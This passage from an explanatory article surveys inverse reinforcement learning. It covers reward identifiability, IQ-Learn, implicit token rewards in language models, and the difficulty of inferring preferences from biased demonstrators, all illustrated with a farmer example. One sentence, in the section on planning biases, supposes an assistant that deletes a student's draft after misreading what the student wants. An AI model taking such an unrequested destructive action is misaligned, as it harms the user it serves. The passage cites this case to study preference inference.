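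Kang proves that the split is correct up to a constant, meaning that h = V + c and g = r + (1 − γ)c for some number c, if four conditions hold. The reward and g must depend only on the state. Transitions must be deterministic. Every state must be the successor of some state, and the chains of linked successors described earlier must connect all the states. The training must reach the exact optimum.

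Because f is correct on every move, the errors in g and h satisfy u(s) + w(s') = 0, where u is the error in g minus the error in h, and w is γ times the error in h. Two successors of the same state therefore have the same w. Since the links connect all the states, w is constant, and so u is constant too.

The ambiguity returns if any of the conditions is dropped. If g may depend on the action, every potential-based shaping of the reward gives the same f. If a forced wait breaks the links, reward can again move between Growing and Harvest.

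Chance causes a different problem, because f depends on the next state while the expert's choice probability does not. In the version where the wage arrives in the state Paid, with a reward of 8.56, suppose hail destroys half of all plantings. The farmer plants with log-probability −3.68, and for an exact fit f must equal this value whether or not the crop survives, so h(Growing) must equal h(end). If the end has a value of zero, a surviving crop must too, and the reward in Paid falls to 4.06. This reward reproduces the 2.5 per cent share of plantings exactly, whereas no exact fit exists with the true reward of 8.56.

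In 2024 work on random environments, Zhan and colleagues replaced h(s') with its average under a learned transition model. This makes an exact fit possible again. Kang points out that the split is still not unique unless the actions lead to sufficiently different distributions over next states.

In 2017, Fu and colleagues tested whether a reward learned by AIRL in one environment could be used to train a new agent in another. In the first task, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and they moved the opening in the wall to the other side before training the new agent. With a state-only g, the new agent scored −8.8, almost as good as the −8.5 of an agent trained on the true reward. When g could depend on the action, the score was −31.2. In the second task, a four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. The new agent scored 130 with the state-only reward, −41 with the reward that depended on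 actions, and 316 with the true reward. These results are consistent with Kang's analysis, since a g that depends on the action can include values that hold only in the old environment. The true rewards in both tasks fit the state-only assumption fairly well, so the tests could not show what happens when an expert likes or dislikes the action itself.

### Choosing the smallest reward

*IQ-Learn*, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no discriminator. It uses the fact that every Q function has a reward under which it is correct:

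r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V_Q(s')], where V_Q is the soft value that Q implies.

The algorithm can therefore search over Q directly and calculate the reward at the end. It maximises the average of r_Q over the expert's steps, minus (1 − γ) times the average starting value, minus a penalty on the size of r_Q, such as its average square. Because discounted values cancel along a trajectory, the first two terms together equal the average log-likelihood of the expert's actions. Kang shows that adding any function c(s) to Q therefore changes these two terms by equal and opposite amounts, so only the penalty distinguishes between the rewards in the feasible set.

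In the original field example, if the end is worth nothing and the penalty is too weak to disturb the fit, the penalty selects a reward of 0.095 for each of planting, growing and harvest, and −0.14 for the wage. If we also fix the wage at 7.7, the three rewards become 2.99 each. The penalty weights every reward by how often the expert receives it, discounted for delay, which removes the bias towards early rewards that a plain sum of squares had in the previous section. But we have no more reason to spread the reward evenly over the season than to put it all on planting. If an unrewarded step is added before the harvest, the even reward with the wage fixed at 7.7 predicts that the farmer plants 54 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 40.

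*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar penalty in a method for continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot hand. The method first trains a *diffusion policy*, a network that turns random noise into an expert-like action in many small steps. To do this, the network learns in which direction a small change to an action would make it more typical of the expert. For a soft-optimal expert, Q also increases fastest in this direction, so the method can fit Q to it without training a separate imitator.

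Comparing actions within a state doesn't reveal the overall level of Q there, so Q is known only up to an offset b(s). Chen and colleagues choose the offset that keeps the implied rewards small and gives a value of zero to states where the task has ended. A final network then learns the reward from the Bellman equation. They call the method loop-free because each stage runs once. Besides the demonstrations, the method uses a second log from a simple reference policy, such as random actions.

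Tests of the loop-free method covered three mazes, a simulated kitchen, a block-pushing task and a task in which a robot hand turns a pen. The simulators' true rewards were available, so the learned rewards could be compared with them directly. The average correlation between the two was 0.77 for the loop-free method, 0.69 for the best rival (a maximum-likelihood method), 0.66 for AIRL and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. Training took 41 to 69 per cent less time than with the fastest rival. Removing the offset made the results worse in every task.

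A correlation of 0.77 leaves about 40 per cent of the variation in the true reward unexplained. In the mazes and the kitchen, Chen and colleagues also trained new policies on the learned rewards, but they tested them in the original environment, where any potential-based shaping of the true reward would have done well. Zero values at the end of a task provide more reliable information than small rewards, but in the field example even a known end does not determine how the reward is split between planting and harvest. The offset stage also squares a reward calculated from a single next state, so double-sampling bias would affect it in an environment with more randomness than these simulators.

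### How much data is enough?

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli avoided choosing a single reward, and asked in 2023 how many samples it takes to estimate the whole feasible set for an expert who always acts optimally. Their observer has a *generative model*, which returns a random next state for any state and action the observer names. They require every reward in the estimated set to lie within ε of one in the true set, and the reverse. For a task of H steps, any method that achieves this with probability 1 − δ needs a number of samples of the order of

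H³|S||A|(|S| + log(1/δ))/ε².

Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the necessary data by eight. A generative model guarantees coverage because the observer can query what would have happened after planting, even if the farmer always took the wage. An observer who has only recordings can't choose which actions to sample. In 2024, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli therefore redefined the feasible set for fixed logs, so that estimating it depends on what the log covers.

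Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study a soft-optimal expert and choose a single reward from the feasible set, the one with the smallest average square over the states and actions the expert visits. A weak IQ-Learn penalty makes a similar choice. They call this reward canonical, and their guarantees concern the distance to it rather than to the expert's true reward.

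If the observer could calculate the canonical reward exactly from an estimated policy, the horizon would not amplify the error, because the calculation is an orthogonal projection, which never makes an error larger. But the calculation requires the true transition probabilities and the long-run frequency of each state, so Belomestny and colleagues also give a version that works from the log. Its error bound has one term proportional to 1/(1 − γ), from approximating the transitions with a limited set of functions, and another proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁴, from using the estimated policy in place of the true one. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the first term by 10 and the second by 10,000. These are upper limits with very large constants, so the actual error may grow much more slowly.

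Both versions assume that the starting point's influence on the expert's process fades quickly and that every candidate policy takes each action with at least some minimum probability. The error is averaged over the expert's state visits, so it can be small even if the learned reward is badly wrong in a state the expert rarely enters.

High-dimensional states require a lot of data, even with exact projection. If Q has smoothness β and the state has d continuous variables, the squared error shrinks as N^(−2β/(d + 2β)), apart from logarithmic factors. With β = 1, cutting this error to a tenth takes about 32 times as much data for one variable and a million times as much for ten. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent for a closely related problem in which the choice of v is fixed in advance. The need for so much data therefore comes from learning the policy, which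 precedes any attempt to determine the reward.

Learning is much faster if the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound on the gap between the learned behaviour and the expert's then shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories. Earlier bounds shrank only as 1/√n and grew with the square of the horizon. The new result does not require the expert to visit every state, but the observer must be able to compute or learn soft-optimal policies in the environment, so recordings alone are not enough. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do substantially better when transitions are deterministic.

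The fast rate applies only once n is large enough. The number of trajectories needed grows with the square of the largest total of feature advantages in a trajectory. If the environment is deterministic, this total is at most twice the largest total of the features themselves. If the environment is random, the bound is T times as large, so the number of trajectories needed can rise by a factor of T². The number also grows as the loss function becomes flatter in its flattest direction. If half of the farmer's decisions concern fields with a two-step delay and half concern fields with a three-step delay, the curvature is about 0.38 in the steepest direction and 1/4,000 in the flattest, which trades planting against harvest. Estimating the overall value of planting therefore takes far fewer trajectories than estimating how that value is split between planting and harvest.

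Choosing a method is also harder when the environment is random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's loss is convex, so every local minimum is a global one. Maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions would probably use the data more efficiently in random environments, but that problem is generally not convex in the reward weights. It is an open question whether any method can be both efficient with data and practical to compute in that case.

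Comparing policies in the old environment requires no choice of v. For these comparisons, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* derives confidence intervals that narrow as 1/√n, even when flexible machine-learning methods estimate the policy and the transitions. This requires a strong coverage assumption, with positive lower limits on the probability of every action and on the densities of states and transitions. The field example violates this assumption because planting never leads straight to Harvest.

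### Rewards read from language models

Since 2025, several groups have applied the same equations to language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. The model takes the place of the soft-optimal expert.

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu et al., 2025) treats a language model's logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities, as action values. The reward for a token is its logit minus the soft value of the text up to and including that token. Li, Xu and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a form of offline IRL. In their experiments, scoring responses with these rewards worked better than prompting a language model to judge them.

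The telescoping result shows which part of such a reward has a basis in the model's probabilities. Without discounting, and with no value after the last token, the rewards of a response add up to

log-probability of the response + V(prompt).

As with whole seasons that start in Field, the probabilities determine the differences in total reward between responses to one prompt, but not how each total divides among the tokens. Suppose a response has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, and all soft values are zero. The token rewards are −0.69 and −0.22. If we add 5 to every logit that the model computes after the first token, the probabilities do not change, but the rewards become −5.69 and 4.78. Training a model to predict the next token does not directly constrain this shift, so any apparent pattern of good and bad tokens depends partly on whatever shift training happened to produce.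 Tests that compare whole responses to the same prompt cannot detect the problem, because the total is still −0.92.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) avoids arbitrary logits by giving each token a reward proportional to the logarithm of its probability under a trained model divided by its probability under a reference model. The training signal is whether the final answer was right. Both models' probabilities sum to one, which fixes how the reward is divided among tokens, just as setting all the values to zero gave the log-policy reward in the field example. A token then gets credit for making a correct answer more likely. This can help teach a model to solve problems, since it brings a late reward forward to the steps that led to it. The token rewards are not evidence that anyone values those steps for themselves, because the method derives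 them from whether the final answer was right.

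## What happens when the expert does not plan as the model assumes?

The methods described so far assume that the observer knows how the expert plans, and usually that the expert knows how the environment works. Real experts misjudge delays, give in to temptation and make mistakes. An observer whose model leaves this out will adjust its estimate of the reward to fit the resulting behaviour.

### A farmer who misjudges the wait

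Suppose the farmer in Field wrongly believes that the harvest comes one step after planting instead of two. The farmer then values planting at 0.9 × 10 = 9, and plants 79 per cent of the time instead of 60. An observer who uses the true delay and assumes that only the harvest brings a reward will infer that the harvest is worth 9/0.81, or about 11.1. An observer who uses the true delay but already knows that the harvest is worth 10 will conclude that the farmer gets a reward of 0.9 from planting itself.

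Watching the farmer choose between faster and slower varieties may not reveal the mistake. If the error is fixed, and the farmer expects every crop one step too soon, a crop that takes d steps seems to be worth 0.9^(d−1) × 10. This is about 0.9^d × 11.1, so the farmer appears to want the harvest more, and the inflated reward predicts the farmer's choices correctly at every delay. If the error is instead proportional, and the farmer halves every delay, the crop seems to be worth 0.9^(d/2) × 10, as it would to a well-informed but more patient farmer with a discount factor of √0.9, or about 0.95.

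The explanations make different predictions once the farmer learns the truth. The share of plantings will fall to 60 per cent, but an observer who has inferred a reward of 11.1 will expect no change. The observer could also ask the farmer when the crop will be ripe.

Rawat and Rust describe both econometrics and IRL as assuming that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. A farmer with mistaken beliefs can satisfy this assumption, but the observer then needs to know what the farmer believes. Most methods use the true transition probabilities instead.

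*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) illustrates the planning fallacy with a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. If we model the student as noisily rational, we can't tell whether they underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. If we instead attribute the lateness to short-sightedness, we might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

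### Every reward has a planner to match

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a *planner*. The planner includes all the expert's biases and false beliefs. They ask whether an observer who knows exactly what the expert would do in every state can work out both the planner and the reward.

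Without further assumptions, the observer cannot rule out any reward at all. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that turns the reward into the policy, because a planner may ignore the reward and always return that policy. All of these explanations fit a farmer who always plants:

- The farmer is rational, with a reward of 10 for the harvest and 7.7 for the wage.
- The farmer plants out of habit and has a reward of zero for everything.
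- The farmer considers only immediate rewards, and gets 1 for planting and 0 for the wage.
- The farmer always picks the worst option, with rewards of −10 for the harvest and −7.7 for the wage.

The third explanation assigns all the reward to planting and none to the harvest. The fourth is the hardest to rule out from the evidence, because the perverse farmer responds to every change exactly as the rational one would. With softmax noise, both plant 60 per cent of the time, falling to 40 per cent if the crop needs an extra step. Observing the expert in more environments can separate the reward for planting from the reward for the harvest, but it can't distinguish these two farmers.

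An assistant that treated every reward as possible would have no safe way to act. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the assistant follows, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not help

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the habit explanation or the one in which the farmer considers only immediate rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any planner and reward that explain the behaviour can be combined to produce it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. These two explanations add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest available.

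The perverse explanation is about as simple as the rational one, because we get it by reversing the signs of the rewards and having the planner reverse them back. So if we choose between explanations by their simplicity, we cannot even tell whether the farmer wants a harvest or wants to avoid one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable explanation would have to specify the strength of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number raises what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and people's views of their own values can depend on the order in which they are asked questions.

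This conjecture could be wrong, because the shortest program that produces a person's behaviour may compute it from their actual goals and biases. The reasonable explanation would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, but simplicity still wouldn't favour it over them. The argument about reversed signs would be unaffected.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If we limit only the complexity of the reward, the habit explanation is favoured because its reward is zero. If we limit only the planner's complexity, few planners are simpler than one that chooses the largest immediate reward. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the degenerate explanations either. The argument does depend on the programming language, since a contrived language could give the reasonable explanation a very short program. It assumes a language in which basic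 operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs.

### Evidence from outside the record

People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and these judgements often agree. From this agreement, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone, which they call *normative assumptions*. One such assumption could be that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want, which would rule out the perverse farmer.

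We can also look at how the expert makes a decision. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She calls his bet. This could be because she wants the money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and has judged from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This requires knowing what the program's variables represent, which is much harder to establish for a brain.

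It is more practical to watch the expert in a task with known rewards. Suppose the farmer manages a field for someone else, cares only about the pay, and gets 7.7 for the wage or 10 for a harvest. If the farmer plants 79 per cent of the time, the observer learns that the farmer treats a payment two steps away as worth 0.9 of its size instead of 0.81. The observer can then apply the same factor to the farmer's own field and get the correct harvest reward of 10. The observer does not need to know whether the cause is patience or a false belief, as long as the farmer plans the same way on both fields.

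Shah and colleagues tested this idea on simulated demonstrators in random grids of 196 cells. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, discounted hyperbolically, or misjudged how often their moves would go astray. Each kind also had a noisy version, for a total of 12. A neural network learned to imitate the demonstrator's planning from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. A second method used no known rewards. Its network first learned to plan optimally, then adjusted its planning and the inferred rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

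They scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring the true reward this earned as a share of the maximum possible. The average was 90 per cent with known rewards and 86 per cent without. The same network averaged 80 per cent when it assumed that every demonstrator was noisily rational and 67 per cent when it assumed that they were all optimal. The method without known rewards averaged only 3 per cent if it skipped the initial training in optimal planning. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since the method then included no assumption that demonstrators try to do well.

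The neural network also planned poorly. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm scored 98 per cent, against 87 per cent for the network trained on known rewards. The exact algorithm also did better for every biased demonstrator without noise, although it did not model the biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that the harm from inaccurate learned planning outweighed the benefit of learning biases, but their detailed results show the reverse for most noisy demonstrators. With noisy hyperbolic discounters, for example, the exact algorithm scored about 48 per cent and the network about 99.

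A high score also doesn't show that the inferred rewards were accurate, because finding the best square and staying there was enough to score well. People may plan differently for different tasks. For example, a farmer might be careful with an employer's field but too optimistic about their own.

### When a wrong model gives a usable reward

Every model of a person is partly wrong, so it is useful to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, represent the observer's model as a function f from rewards to policies, and the expert's actual way of planning as another such function, g. If the true reward is R, an algorithm with unlimited data finds some reward R' for which f(R') = g(R). The model is *robust* to the error if every such R' is equivalent to R. The weaker of their two standards of equivalence requires R and R' to have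 the same optimal policies in the given environment, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates many errors, as long as the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Suppose the farmer chooses the better option 80 per cent of the time, however small its advantage. An observer who assumes softmax choices infers that the harvest is worth 11.2 and correctly concludes that planting is better than the wage. But this holds only in the original environment. If the crop needs an extra step, the inferred reward still ranks planting higher, at 8.2 against 7.7, although the wage is now better.

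By the stronger standard, both the Boltzmann-rational and the entropy models are robust only to a wrong noise level λ. If λ is 2 and the observer assumes 1, the observer infers that the harvest is worth 9.75, which is slightly wrong but keeps the options in the right order. A model in which the expert always acts optimally is not robust to any error, even by the weaker standard.

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, except in special cases. One such case is a reward known to lie on a single transition, because the discount factor then has no effect on which policies are optimal. The field example has rewards for both the wage and the harvest, so this exception does not apply. An observer who assumes γ = 0.95 instead of 0.9 will infer a harvest reward of 8.98. With that reward, planting is worth 7.27 at the farmer's true discount factor,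 which is less than the wage.

### How small errors become large

Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a reward with similar optimal policies, but left the question open. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, shows that this is not guaranteed. It measures the distance between two rewards by removing differences that never affect how policies are ranked, such as potential shaping, and rescaling what remains to the same length. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they point in opposite directions.

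The paper proves that however small the error in γ, the distance between the rescaled rewards can be 0.5 or more, where 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The same is true of errors in the transition probabilities. Potential shaping causes the problem with γ. Shaping does not affect the expert's behaviour under the assumed discount factor, but it does not quite cancel under a slightly different one. If the potential is large enough, the remainder can outweigh everything else in the reward.

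This can happen when an action has a large immediate cost and a large delayed benefit. Suppose planting costs the farmer 81 and the harvest is worth 110. Planting is then worth 0.81 × 110 − 81 = 8.1, as before. An observer who knows the cost but assumes γ = 0.91 will infer a harvest reward of 107.6. With that reward and the true γ of 0.9, planting is worth only 6.2, so the observer would advise the farmer to take the wage. Overlooking a 2 per cent chance of losing the crop would cause almost the same mistake. In the original field example, where planting costs nothing, assuming γ = 0.91 lowers the inferred harvest reward only to 9.78, and the advice is still right.

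Small errors in the observed policy can also produce a large distance. A farmer who plants 50.2 per cent of the time slightly prefers planting, while one who plants 49.8 per cent of the time slightly prefers the wage. The distance between them can be 1, although neither would lose much by following the other's preference. The measure does not account for the strength of preferences, so it can give a large distance for a mistake that would cause little loss.

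These theorems are about the worst rewards that fit the expert's behaviour, not typical ones. The paper suggests that limiting the candidate rewards could rule out the worst cases, as long as the true reward is still a candidate.

The observer may also be wrong about which options the expert had. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work showing that such errors can be catastrophic. For example, a farmer who has never heard of the paid job will plant every season. An observer who thinks the farmer keeps turning the job down may infer an enormous reward for the harvest.

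### Biased demonstrators in simulations

In the bachelor's thesis *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior* (Delft University of Technology, 2023), Zatezalo tested maximum-entropy IRL on demonstrators that were exponential, naive hyperbolic or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. They moved on a grid of 36 cells with a small, a medium and a large reward, and the large one was the furthest away.

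With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the exponential discounter went to the medium reward in 73 per cent of runs, the small one in 18 per cent and the large one in 9 per cent. Agents trained on the inferred rewards reached the large reward only if the demonstrator's γ was above 0.95. With less patient demonstrators, the inference in effect missed the large, distant reward, even though they sometimes collected it.

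Zatezalo also compared the paths of biased agents with those of a nearly unbiased one. The similarity was at most 43 per cent for sophisticated agents and 39 per cent for naive ones, and it was lower when the agents discounted more steeply. This is weak evidence about the inferred rewards, because an impatient agent should take different paths from a patient one even if both have the same reward. Zatezalo did not measure the error in the inferred rewards directly, and acknowledges in the thesis that the hyperbolic agents may not behave exactly as intended.

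A bias can help an observer who knows about it. Suppose the farmer considers only immediate rewards. The log-odds of planting are then p − 7.7, where p is the reward for planting itself, so the observer can work out p exactly. But the farmer's choices don't depend on the reward for the harvest, so the observer can't infer it from them. If the farmer gets nothing from planting but would value a harvest at 10, they will plant about once in 2,200 seasons. An observer who wrongly assumes the farmer is far-sighted will then conclude that the harvest is worth nothing.

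Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied such effects systematically by simulating biases as changes to parts of the Bellman equation, such as the discounting, the transition probabilities or the choice of the best action. In random environments with ten states and 64 possible rewards, they calculated how much probability an observer would assign to the true reward after seeing the demonstrator act. When the observer knew the bias and had enough data, every type of bias except one based on prospect theory had at least one setting that was more informative than perfect rationality.

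A rational expert may act the same way under many different rewards. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four rewards tested. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they tried to overtake by leaving the road. The cosine similarity between the inferred and true reward weights, which is 1 if they have the same proportions, was 0.999 when the driver planned three steps ahead and 0.35 when they planned seven.

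If the observer assumed that a biased demonstrator was noisily rational, the inference could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. But Chan and colleagues found that the observer's model did not have to be exact. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do better than assuming noisy rationality. Treating a demonstrator with a short horizon as one with a low discount factor, or the reverse, was often enough too. All the demonstrators were simulated, because nobody knows the true rewards of real people well enough to check the inferences.

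### Demonstrators known only to be imperfect

An observer may know roughly how well a demonstrator performs without knowing why they fall short. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* has the observer state a maximum loss ε for each demonstrator, compared with optimal behaviour. A reward is feasible if no demonstrator loses more than their stated maximum under it. Each demonstrator adds linear constraints, so additional demonstrators cannot enlarge the feasible set.

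Suppose one farmer always takes the wage and loses at most 0.5 per season as a result, so planting is worth at most 8.2. A second farmer plants in 80 per cent of seasons, chosen at random, and loses at most 0.16 per season. This farmer loses 0.2 times the difference between planting and the wage if planting is better, and 0.8 times the difference if it is worse, so planting must be worth between 7.5 and 8.5. If only the harvest brings a reward, the two farmers' behaviour together implies that the harvest is worth between 9.3 and 10.1. Neither farmer behaves optimally, but the observer can find these bounds without modelling their mistakes.

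The paper gives two guarantees for recovering rewards under which the true optimal policy is best. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators visits states and takes actions about as often as an optimal expert would, and their stated maximum losses are small. The second can apply even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. The demonstrators must vary enough that, under every seriously wrong reward, at least one would lose more than their stated maximum, and the stated maximums must be fairly tight. The paper also constructs cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error while the first guarantee's bound becomes arbitrarily small. Its experiments on grids and on fine-tuning language models agree with the theory.

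A maximum loss is itself a normative assumption, because it limits how badly the demonstrator can do by their own standards. It rules out the perverse farmer, but the observer must get it from a source other than the demonstrations. If the observer assumes that the farmer who takes the wage loses at most 0.1, when the true loss is 0.4, the observer will conclude that the harvest is worth at most 9.6, and the true reward will no longer be feasible.
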